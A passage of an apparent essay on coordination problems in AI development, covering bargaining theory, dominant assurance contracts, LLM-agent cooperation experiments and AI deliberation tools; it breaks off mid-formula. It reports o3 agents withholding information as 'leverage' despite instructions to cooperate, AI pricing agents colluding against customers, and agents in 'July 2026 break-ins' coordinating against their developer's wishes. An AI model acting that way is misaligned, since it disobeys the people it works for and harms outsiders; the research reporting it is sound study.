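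Dixit and Olson also find that the efficient equilibrium disappears with even very small transaction costs. If joining costs each developer 2 in staff time, a member of a group of three would lose a net 0.33, so nobody joins. The developers forgo a joint gain of 75 to avoid spending 6 on meetings. Cheaper bargaining would help, but it would only return them to the choice between drawing lots and a 6% chance.

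The costs of preparing to negotiate can prevent a worthwhile deal even when only two parties are involved. Suppose two firms expect to split a gain of 10 equally, but one must first spend 6 on lawyers and the other must spend 1. The talks would produce a net gain of 3, but the first firm would lose 1 by taking part. The second firm could offer to pay some of the first firm's bill, but *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) points out that negotiating such an offer has preparation costs of its own. If the first firm could use an AI lawyer that charged 2 instead, it would gain 3 by taking part and wouldn't need the second firm's help.

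*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) reports an experiment in which people played Dixit and Olson's game. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but staying away did less damage than the theory predicts.

### Contracts that remove the reason to stay away

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. A resident who works on the dike alone wastes effort worth 100. If the others build it, a resident gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying home.

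A resident is better off staying at home whether or not the others build the dike, but for different reasons. Residents who expect the others to stay at home don't want to waste their effort, while those who expect the others to build the dike want to free-ride. Tabarrok imagines a town where everyone would refuse to free-ride but nobody knows that the others feel this way. The residents might still all stay at home because they expect the dike to fail. People who disagree about AI are partly disagreeing about which of these motives keeps developers from contributing to collectively beneficial AI.

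An assurance contract takes effect only if enough people sign it, so nobody who signs risks wasting their effort. If it requires everyone's signature, it also prevents free-riding. In the monitoring example, each of the ten developers could promise to pay 2.5 if all the others promise too. A developer that signs gains 7.5 if the other nine also sign, but if it refuses, there is no scheme.

This turns the problem into something like a stag hunt. If signing takes even a little effort, a developer that expects someone else to refuse won't sign, so everyone refusing is also an equilibrium. The developers' commitment to go ahead only if all ten sign must also be credible. If one refused, the other nine could still run the scheme for 2.78 each, leaving each with a net gain of 7.22. A developer that expects them to do this will refuse to sign.

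Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a payment to those who signed if the contract fails. Suppose an outside organiser asks each developer to pledge 3. If all ten pledge, the organiser runs the scheme. Otherwise it collects nothing and pays 1 to every developer that pledged.

| Developer's choice | The other nine all pledge | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 7 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

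Pledging is the better choice whatever the others do, so a developer no longer needs to trust them. All ten pledge, the organiser collects 30 and spends 25, and in theory it never has to pay the bonus. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price down towards the cost of 2.5 each.

Dominant assurance contracts have some experimental support. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), an essay by Tabarrok, cites an experiment by Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas in which these contracts increased the provision of public goods. Tabarrok has since run more experiments, and he writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the contracts work, though he is judging his own invention. The results also don't fully match the theory. According to the Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, organisers end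 up paying the bonus about a third of the time, and the best results come from offering it only to early contributors.

A larger weakness is that the organiser has to know roughly what the good is worth to each developer. Suppose one of the ten developers thinks AI is fairly safe and values the monitoring scheme at only 2. If it expects the other nine to pledge, it will refuse to pay 3, and the scheme will fail. The organiser could require only nine pledges, but then each developer could hope to be the one that benefits without paying.

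Tabarrok considers a case where people's values are private and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a large group, a profit-maximising organiser will require about half of the people to sign and will get enough signatures only half of the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that the contracts can't raise much money for this reason, but suggests that very capable AI might do better by predicting what people value.

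### Repeated talks and conditional promises

Developers might not need an outside organiser if they could keep negotiating. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) presents a model in which the parties can renegotiate in the next round if anyone stays away from the talks. If the talks are very unlikely to break off between rounds, the model has an equilibrium in which everyone joins immediately and they reach an efficient agreement.

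That result is much more hopeful than 6%, and regular contact between a few large developers resembles Okada's model more than a single meeting does. But his result depends on the talks continuing, so, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, it is less reassuring if AGI is close.

AI agents might also make promises that people can't. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni considers agents that commit to programs whose behaviour depends on the other agent's program. In the monitoring example, each developer's agent could commit to paying 2.5 if all the other agents do the same, and to joining no smaller scheme. A developer that refused could no longer count on the other nine to go ahead without it, because their agents would have committed not to.

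An agent that can commit to cooperating can also commit to refusing. One developer's agent might be the first to commit to paying nothing, and the other nine would then do best by funding the scheme without it. If eight agents did this at once, only two would be left to pay and the scheme would fail. In DiGiovanni's model, two agents that lock in demands for 50% and 70% of the same resource cannot agree, so each does what it had planned to do without a deal, which might include fighting. The model leaves out private information and promises that are only partly believable, so real negotiations could be harder.

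Greater intelligence might not prevent bargaining failures. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have failed to settle the Cuban missile crisis. Two deals may both be much better than a war, but if each side prefers a different one, rationality doesn't determine which one they should choose.

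Bargainers may also disagree about what is fair. Torges cites experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Western students offered 42% to 48% on average, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Separately trained AI agents could differ in a similar way, and one might reject an offer that the other considered generous. Torges thinks developers should settle these questions early, while they still don't know which rules will favour them. This seems sensible, although developers would then have to bargain over those rules.

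### Whether the two barriers can be separated

Some people would call it a mistake to ask whether incentives or coordination tools matter more. Their best argument comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who founded mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules that depend on information held by the people who will live under them. Hurwicz treated a mechanism as a system for exchanging messages. Such a system fails unless the messages carry enough information to find a good outcome and people have a reason to send truthful ones.

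Suppose a safety test would spare the public 5 units of harm. It costs the developer either 2 or 8 units, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. Running the test gains society 3 units if it costs 2, and loses 3 if it costs 8. If a regulator asked the developer for the cost, the developer would say 8 to avoid testing.

The regulator could instead charge the developer for skipping the test. The developer would then compare the charge with the true cost of the test, and the regulator would not need to know that cost.

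| Charge for skipping the test | If the test costs 2 | If the test costs 8 | Average gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer skips it | Developer skips it | 0 |
| 5 | Developer runs it | Developer skips it | 1.5 |
| 10 | Developer runs it | Developer runs it | 0 |

However, the charge has to be close to the harm, and the regulator may not know how large the harm is. Hospitals know how much a day without computers would harm them, and banks know how much they lose to fraud. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is like this, existing only in scattered and often contradictory pieces, and that nobody can gather it all or convey it properly in statistics.

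If the regulator asks the hospitals, they have a reason to exaggerate, because a higher charge makes developers test more at no cost to the hospitals. To set the right charge, the regulator therefore also needs to give the hospitals an incentive to answer truthfully.

Hayek's answer was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. They learn from the price that tin is scarcer, and because they have to pay it, they also have a reason to act on that. But there is no market price for the risk that an AI model will harm a stranger, so someone has to supply the information and the incentive separately.

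This is a good argument against the idea that better payoffs or better tools could be enough on their own, but it doesn't show that we can never rank the two. The ranking depends on which one is missing. If the regulator knows that the harm is 5 but has no legal power to charge anyone, a new law is worth 1.5 and more research is worth nothing. If it has the power but has set the charge at 1, the research is worth 1.5 and another law is worth nothing.

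The argument is strongest when the regulator has neither the power nor the knowledge. Gaining one will achieve nothing until it also gains the other, so it makes no sense to credit the whole gain to whichever comes second. AI may be close to this position if, as the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories believe, both the laws and the tools for slowing down are missing.

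## What experiments with AI agents show

Researchers can't rerun the AI race to compare the effects of a new law and better inspectors, but they can run a rough equivalent by putting several AI agents in a game and changing either the payoffs or the means of coordination. Two experiments from 2026 used agents that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An agent could gain by letting the others down in only one of these experiments.

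### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten agents in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. An agent always has two tasks. Each task needs four pieces chosen at random, and finishing it earns the agent $10,000. A public directory lists who has which piece, and agents can ask for pieces and send copies as often as they like, at no cost. All the agents are told to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate.

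An agent can request and receive its missing pieces in one round, then submit the task in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in all. A simple program that always asked, replied and submitted averaged 204 tasks, slightly more because the agents gradually built up a stock of useful pieces.

An agent earns the same whether or not it helps, so there is no incentive problem here. The agents also have a free communication channel, a directory and a common goal. Whether incentives or missing coordination tools are the main limit, agents that follow their instructions should finish close to 204 tasks.

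Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, five times each, with all ten agents running on the same model, and most fell far short of the ceiling. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 78.9% of it, o3-mini reached 50.4%, and o3, a more capable model from the same developer as o3-mini, reached only 16.9%. A model's place in a popular chatbot ranking barely predicted its score, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

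### Unwilling or unable

An agent might fail because it won't share information or because it can't organise its own work. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues used software to handle one side of the exchange. When software makes all the requests, a low score suggests that agents are withholding replies. If software sends all the replies instead, a low score suggests that agents don't request the right things or don't submit finished tasks. The scores below are percentages of the ceiling.

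| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software sends replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash seems to cooperate, but in a disorganised way. o3 seems organised but uncooperative, since it performs almost perfectly once it no longer has to decide whether to reply. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly because they don't cooperate.

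The agents' private notes support this for o3. About 39% of o3's notes mention withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would make a great bargaining chip, although the game has no market and a trade is never better than simply sharing. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such notes may rationalise a choice rather than explain it.

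The diagnosis doesn't fit o3-mini nearly as well. Automatic requests should help a model or make no difference, but o3-mini's score fell by two thirds and GPT-5-mini's by half. The software asked every holder of every missing piece in every round, which may have been more than the models could handle. For o3-mini, messages per finished task rose from about 4 to 23. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks it had the information to finish, down from 95%, and failing to submit its own work doesn't withhold help from others. Only 0.1% of its notes mention withholding or leverage. Its problem looks more like the kind of congestion that Shahidi and colleagues describe.

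Even o3 was partly disorganised. It submitted fewer than half of the tasks it could have finished, except when software sent the replies.

### A bonus and a protocol

Yadav and colleagues then tried two remedies separately. The first changed incentives by paying agents a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for every piece they sent. The second left payoffs unchanged and gave agents a simple coordination tool, a protocol of asking for everything they needed, sending whatever others asked for, and submitting tasks as soon as they could.

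| Model | Tasks with neither | Tasks with the bonus | Tasks with the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 100 (+190.7%) | 63 (+82.6%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 137 (+74.5%) | 157 (+99.3%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 137 (+46.8%) | 166 (+78.0%) |
| o3-mini | 103 | 123 (+19.6%) | 129 (+25.3%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 163 (+1.1%) | 165 (+2.4%) |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as we would expect if o3 was unwilling to help. But the protocol did better than the bonus for every other model, including the three not in the table, though some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Even GPT-5-mini, which was thought to be unwilling, improved more with clear directions from the protocol than with a bonus for sharing.

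This is some evidence that a shared plan can matter more than payment. However, one line of the protocol orders agents to send information, so the protocol could also have worked by making reluctant agents comply. The original instruction to cooperate let an agent decide that hard bargaining was good for the company, and the protocol removed that discretion.

The bonus was also larger than it sounds. An agent that needed all four pieces for a task triggered $4,000 in bonuses, or 40% of the task's value, and the money came from outside the game. In theory, a one-cent bonus would have been enough, because agents had no reason to withhold pieces.

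A third change hid the other agents' earnings from each agent, along with public messages and its own earlier notes. This raised o3-mini's output by 29%, more than either of the other changes did, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that comparisons made some models competitive, while stronger models used the same information to coordinate. Agents may also have been less confused because they had less to read.

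Performance was worse in a larger group, even though the agents' interests still agreed. A group of 20 agents can complete at most about 400 tasks. When the group grew from ten agents to 20, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 79% of the maximum to 73%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 51%.

### Four ways out of a dilemma

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, studied games in which each agent does better by letting the others down. They told each agent to maximise its own points and used four games:

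- **Prisoner's dilemma:** two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
- **Public goods game:** three players each keep or contribute one unit. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and shares them equally, so a player gets back only half of what it gives.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, which takes them both down to 2.
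- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. If the investor invests and the other keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the other gets 20.

Tewolde and colleagues ran the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran Gemini both with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted it as two models, for a total of six. They added four kinds of mechanism to the games. The prisoner's dilemma can illustrate how each one works.

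In the repeated game, the same agents have an 80% chance of playing another round after each one, so the game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 2 per round, or 10 on average. Defecting immediately earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later one, or 7 on average.

With reputation, agents change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners behaved, which helps them distinguish an agent that cheated from one that punished a cheater.

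Mediation lets an agent hand its choice to a mediator that follows a published rule. Under a good rule, the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating therefore commits an agent to cooperate only if the other agent delegates too.

A contract moves points between the players. For example, each player that cooperates could receive 2 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one does, the cooperator ends up with 2 and the defector with 1. If neither does, they get 1 each. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

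The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves, vote on the proposals, and then decide whether to use the winner.

### What the theorem leaves open

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish players. If a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, each mechanism has an equilibrium that produces the better outcome. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if further rounds are likely enough. In the proof, players do their part in the better outcome unless someone deviates, and then return to the original equilibrium. The result is weaker for the simpler form of reputation, because it may rely on threats that players would not want to carry out.

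But the mechanisms also leave the bad equilibrium in place. Here is the repeated prisoner's dilemma again, with the average totals for two strategies:

| | B cooperates until A defects | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates until B defects** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **A always defects** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt. Repetition has removed A's reason to exploit a cooperative partner, but A still needs some trust that B will cooperate. Tools of this kind turn an incentive problem into a milder trust problem. If *p* is the probability that B is willing to cooperate, cooperation is worth 4 + 6*p* to A and defection is worth 5 + 2*p*, so A should cooperate when *p* is above 1/4.

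The contract requires less trust, because once both agents have accepted it, each does best by cooperating even if it expects the other to defect.

### How much cooperation the mechanisms produced

In the table below, 0% is what the agents would earn if everyone defected and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated, averaged over the four games.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection among models |
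|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls language models surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, but it discusses older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

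We should be careful about calling the newer models selfish, because they were told to maximise their own points, and defecting is the correct way to do that in a single game. They mostly cite their own payoffs and equilibrium reasoning in their explanations, even when a mechanism leads them to cooperate. The experiment partly supports both diagnoses, because incentives were enough to prevent cooperation, and the right tools recovered most of the loss without outside money.

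Reputation did much worse than the theorem would suggest, and agents used information about their partners' pasts badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when records were shorter. It also worked better when further rounds were less likely, although the threat of losing future cooperation should then be weaker.

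Agents also needed some skill to write contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts they proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models achieved this only 50% to 67% of the time. One good proposal was often enough, since the whole group could adopt it. Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was the best choice but then picked at random to stay unpredictable.

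The benefits of contracts were very uneven, and a contract that makes a group better off can still be a bad deal for a member that negotiates poorly. Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the full cooperative payoff because other agents paid it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, though its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice.

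### When better-performing models take over

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. With no mechanism, the more cooperative models lose users, and the little cooperation there was nearly disappears. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that use the mechanism badly lose users, and almost all the remaining models cooperate.

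This is encouraging for people who want to build such tools, because it suggests that competition could reinforce cooperation once the tools exist. But the simulation only changes how common each model is, so a developer in it can't train a new model that looks for loopholes in the contracts.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt for comparison, and the ranking of the mechanisms changed:

| Mechanism | Average score in the stag hunt |
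|---|---|
| None | 3.67 |
| Contracts | 4.33 |
| Mediation | 4.71 |
| Repetition | 4.79 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 4.89 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 4.96 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better equilibrium when they had no mechanism. Contracts ranked last among the mechanisms because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still did badly with them. Tewolde and colleagues suspect contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. In a stag hunt, a player needs only a good reason to expect their partner to cooperate, and the partner's record can provide that reason.

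Without any mechanism, selection among models raised the average in the stag hunt to 5.00 but made outcomes worse in the four dilemmas. This matters for AI policy because competition might gradually solve a problem of trust but would worsen a prisoner's dilemma. The evidence is thin, though, with three runs of each combination of models and one version of the stag hunt.

### Three ways that teamwork breaks down

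Agents in *CoopEval* mostly choose between a few labelled actions, whereas real partners also have to talk. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on four tasks from research on human teams. They found three kinds of failure.

Some groups of agents never formed a common plan. In a trading game, each agent could make one shape cheaply but had orders for other shapes, so they all needed to trade. In one group of ten, an agent gave up on trading as the deadline approached and made five kinds of shape itself at a higher cost.

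Other groups understood the situation and still chose badly. In an investment game, agents could double their money privately or put it in a group fund that earned more in total but split the returns equally. In one run, the agents told each other that they were all investing privately because the fund was too risky. Communication worked, and it gave them common knowledge that nobody would contribute.

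The remaining failures happened because agents didn't check what their partners knew. For example, one agent guiding another along a route on a map told it to head for a stone wall without asking whether the wall was on the other agent's map. In the paper's results, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 52% to 98% when the guide could watch the other agent draw, but the paper's description of the set-up is inconsistent about which groups had this view.

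Chen and colleagues also gave some agents advice from theories of teamwork, such as to keep track of what their partners know. In the basic version of the investment game, the advice raised the share of group investments from 0% to 83% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet but left GPT-5.5 below 4%, although both faced the same payoffs. In a task where agents had to pool scattered facts to pick the best candidate, the same advice sometimes made them so polite that they agreed early and never shared the facts that mattered. When messages were also limited, the advice lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 100% to 0%.

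Chen and colleagues report that tighter limits on messages lowered cooperation in the investment game for all four models, but their figures are less clear. For two of the models, cooperation among ordinary agents was already zero and could not fall. Qwen's advised agents cooperated more under the tighter limits, at 83% compared with 57%. The scores for choosing a candidate change in steps of one third, which suggests that each is based on very few votes.

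### Whether training makes agents uncooperative

Models behave so differently under identical payoffs that their training must matter too. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the usual way of building AI prepares it poorly for living with others. Developers train a model on a fixed collection of text, adjust it against a fixed measure of quality and test it on fixed problems, none of which react to what the model does. Trivedi and colleagues call this approach solipsistic because it treats people and other machines as part of a fixed background.

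One hypothetical scenario involves three AI booking services in San Francisco in 2027. Each makes extra restaurant reservations so that its users will have a choice, and the restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Although every system works exactly as its designers specified, tables are empty at fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people can't get a meal.

A more capable AI might foresee these reactions and allow for them. Trivedi and colleagues reply that releasing a powerful system creates situations with no precedent to learn from, and that people change their behaviour when they know a machine is predicting it. They also doubt that a system able to predict everyone would have the right to make decisions for them.

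They don't expect competition to produce cooperation without deliberate design either. Agents would have to meet repeatedly, recognise each other and be able to punish cheats, and selection would have to work before too much damage is done. Online agents may be anonymous, and an owner can retrain an agent or hide behind a shell company. *CoopEval* deliberately supplied most of these missing conditions, so its hopeful results about selection don't contradict this argument.

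The paper has no experiments of its own, and the results from Yadav and colleagues give it mixed support. It predicts behaviour like o3's withholding. But Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which also went through mainstream training, readily helped. Mainstream training evidently doesn't always produce uncooperative agents, at least when helping takes nothing from them and they are instructed to do it. *CoopEval* instructed agents to pursue their own points, so it provides little evidence of how they behave without such instructions.

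Agents that cooperate well with each other can also harm other people. The games don't include any outsiders whom the players' cooperation could harm. Trivedi and colleagues cite studies in which AI pricing agents settled on high prices at customers' expense. In the July 2026 break-ins, OpenAI's agents coordinated very well on something their developer did not want.

### From agents to companies and states

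Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so the rankings of individual models are out of date. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later study, examines the repeated prisoner's dilemma with models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of its hypotheses is that better reasoning makes aggressive strategies more profitable. Another later study, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), reports that signs of similarity can lead models to cooperate. If so, a group of identical agents may cooperate in ways that rival companies would not.

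The logic of the games would be the same for companies and governments, but the success rates might differ because the experiments remove obstacles that developers and states face. Software carries out every contract in *CoopEval*, so no agent can sign and then refuse to pay. All the players know the payoffs, which rules out both the private information that spoils bargains and disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The 80% for contracts is best read as an estimate of what these agents achieve once enforcement is solved. It is very little evidence about the chance of a successful treaty between the United States and China.

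The protocol in the free-helping game has a similar limitation, because it came from an authority that all ten agents obeyed, at least in principle. A company can give such instructions to its own staff or agents, but nobody can give them to two rival states.

People may also respond to the mechanisms differently than AI agents do. Tewolde and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people gave more when third parties repaid their generosity than when the recipients did. The AI agents in their own study cooperated much less under reputation than under repetition. The games weren't identical, but the difference is a reason not to treat language models as stand-ins for human negotiators.

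The results apply most directly where companies and governments let agents negotiate or share information for them. Two organisations that both wanted a deal could lose it because their agents withheld facts, were overwhelmed by messages or misread each other's records. An observer might then blame the organisations' incentives. Withholding information didn't benefit o3, but anyone who saw only that it did so and talked about leverage would probably have guessed otherwise.

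## How tools for group decisions have fared with the public

In *CoopEval*, software carried out whatever the AI agents agreed on. Members of the public rarely have that advantage. A tool may help a thousand people agree on how an AI model should behave, but the company that owns the model can still ignore them. We therefore need to know whether each tool improves a group's decisions and whether anyone with power has let those decisions take effect.

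Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for how much power an organisation has handed over. For a company that sets rules for its own AI, it looks like this:

| Level | What the public's decision does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone |
| 1 | It informs the company, which interprets it as it likes |
| 2 | It takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it by a process or criteria fixed in advance |
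| 3 | It binds the company |
| 4 | It binds the company, and certain events automatically trigger a new public decision |
| 5 | It also settles when and how the public decides |

The people in charge have a good reason not to share control when a tool works badly, but if it works well and still never gets past level 1, they may not want to share control.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

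Fast facilitation, the easiest of Forethought's six proposed tools, already has a working relative. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people, who never spoke to each other. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, they went through these steps:

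1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. Software treats the predicted rankings as votes and selects the drafts that do best.
5. The members rank those drafts themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
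6. The machine writes new drafts that take account of the critiques, and the members vote again.
7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The way the software counts votes favours compromise. Suppose five people consider three drafts: one supports voting at 16, one opposes it, and one would try it in local elections first. Two people rank the supporting draft first, the local trial second and the opposing draft last. Two rank them in the reverse order. The fifth ranks the local trial first and the supporting draft second. The local trial wins because it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, even though only one person ranks it first.

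The machine could instead have added up scores for how much each person liked each draft. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay from the same team, points out that people could then gain influence by exaggerating their feelings. Adding up the scores would also require assuming that one person's strong dislike is comparable with another's.

### What the groups thought of the statements

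Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups and had one member of each write statements for the others. The writers earned a generous bonus for each statement that their group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time.

That is a modest lead over people who had some training but were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found them clearer and more informative. According to the paper's summary, outside judges also rated them higher for fairness, but the panel saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included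 the minority's view.

Participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred any statement they had put more work into, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine sometimes did not use the critiques. Participants ranked the statements higher when it had used them.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group split 80% to 20% would score 60. The average score rose by about eight points after people used the machine. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Among 372 other people, who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement didn't change.

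Groups seemed to converge in the same way when they preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may therefore come from a mediator, human or machine, consulting people privately. The machine's main advantage would then be that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

A machine designed to win approval might favor the majority. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by estimating how much weight each side's opinions had in the text. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

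Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit stayed the same. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the team that built the machine. The participants also heard no expert evidence, which a citizens' assembly would normally provide, and had no authority over the policies they discussed.

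### Whether agreement makes for better decisions

Several critics think agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. In Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think people should deliberate in order to reach consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation* (2025), Palomo Hernández objects that the machine gives people a secondary role. *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay on Communications of the ACM's blog, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democracy.

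Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think it is fair. This answers part of the objection, but people who never meet can't learn to trust each other, and they may need that trust if they later have to carry out their agreement.

A group can also agree on something false. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so misinformed opinions may produce a misinformed statement. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested a different tool in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, using a task with a right answer. Groups of three chatted online to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. For each candidate, everyone saw the same four facts, and each person also saw two that nobody else did. The researchers arranged the facts so that a different candidate looked best to each person. Group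 members could identify the right candidate only by pooling what they knew, and they earned a bonus if they all chose correctly.

In some groups, an AI facilitator summarised the chat, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It was not told which candidate was best.

| Facilitator | Groups in which all three chose correctly | Private facts shared about the right candidate, out of six |
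|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (33%) | 1.7 |
| Messages each member privately | 26 of 46 (57%) | 1.9 |
| Messages the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) | 2.3 |

This is good evidence that the facilitator helped, although with so few groups the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The reason it helped is less clear. Some of the improvement may come from winning over the last dissenter, because a group counted as wrong when two people chose correctly and the third did not, and groups with a facilitator were far more likely to vote unanimously. The group-wide facilitator got people to share more of what they knew, but the small increase with the private one could be due to chance.

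The three participants also wanted the same thing, so nobody had a reason to hide facts. Their problem was purely coordination, and a tool that only summarised and prompted nearly doubled their success. An AI company and its critics might not share information so freely.

For a group of 1,000, the machine's creators suggest forming 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. They haven't shown that this works, and they warn that a statement acceptable to everyone in a huge group might be short and bland. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI saves time for the mediator but not for participants, who still have to read, write and return. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially those already sceptical of AI.

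### How Community Notes looks for agreement between opponents

Community Notes is a far larger attempt to find common ground, and its results determine which notes appear on posts on the social network X. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X looks for notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. If it showed the notes with the highest average rating instead, the larger political side could attach its own notes to its opponents' posts.

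The software predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the baseline for all ratings, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful.
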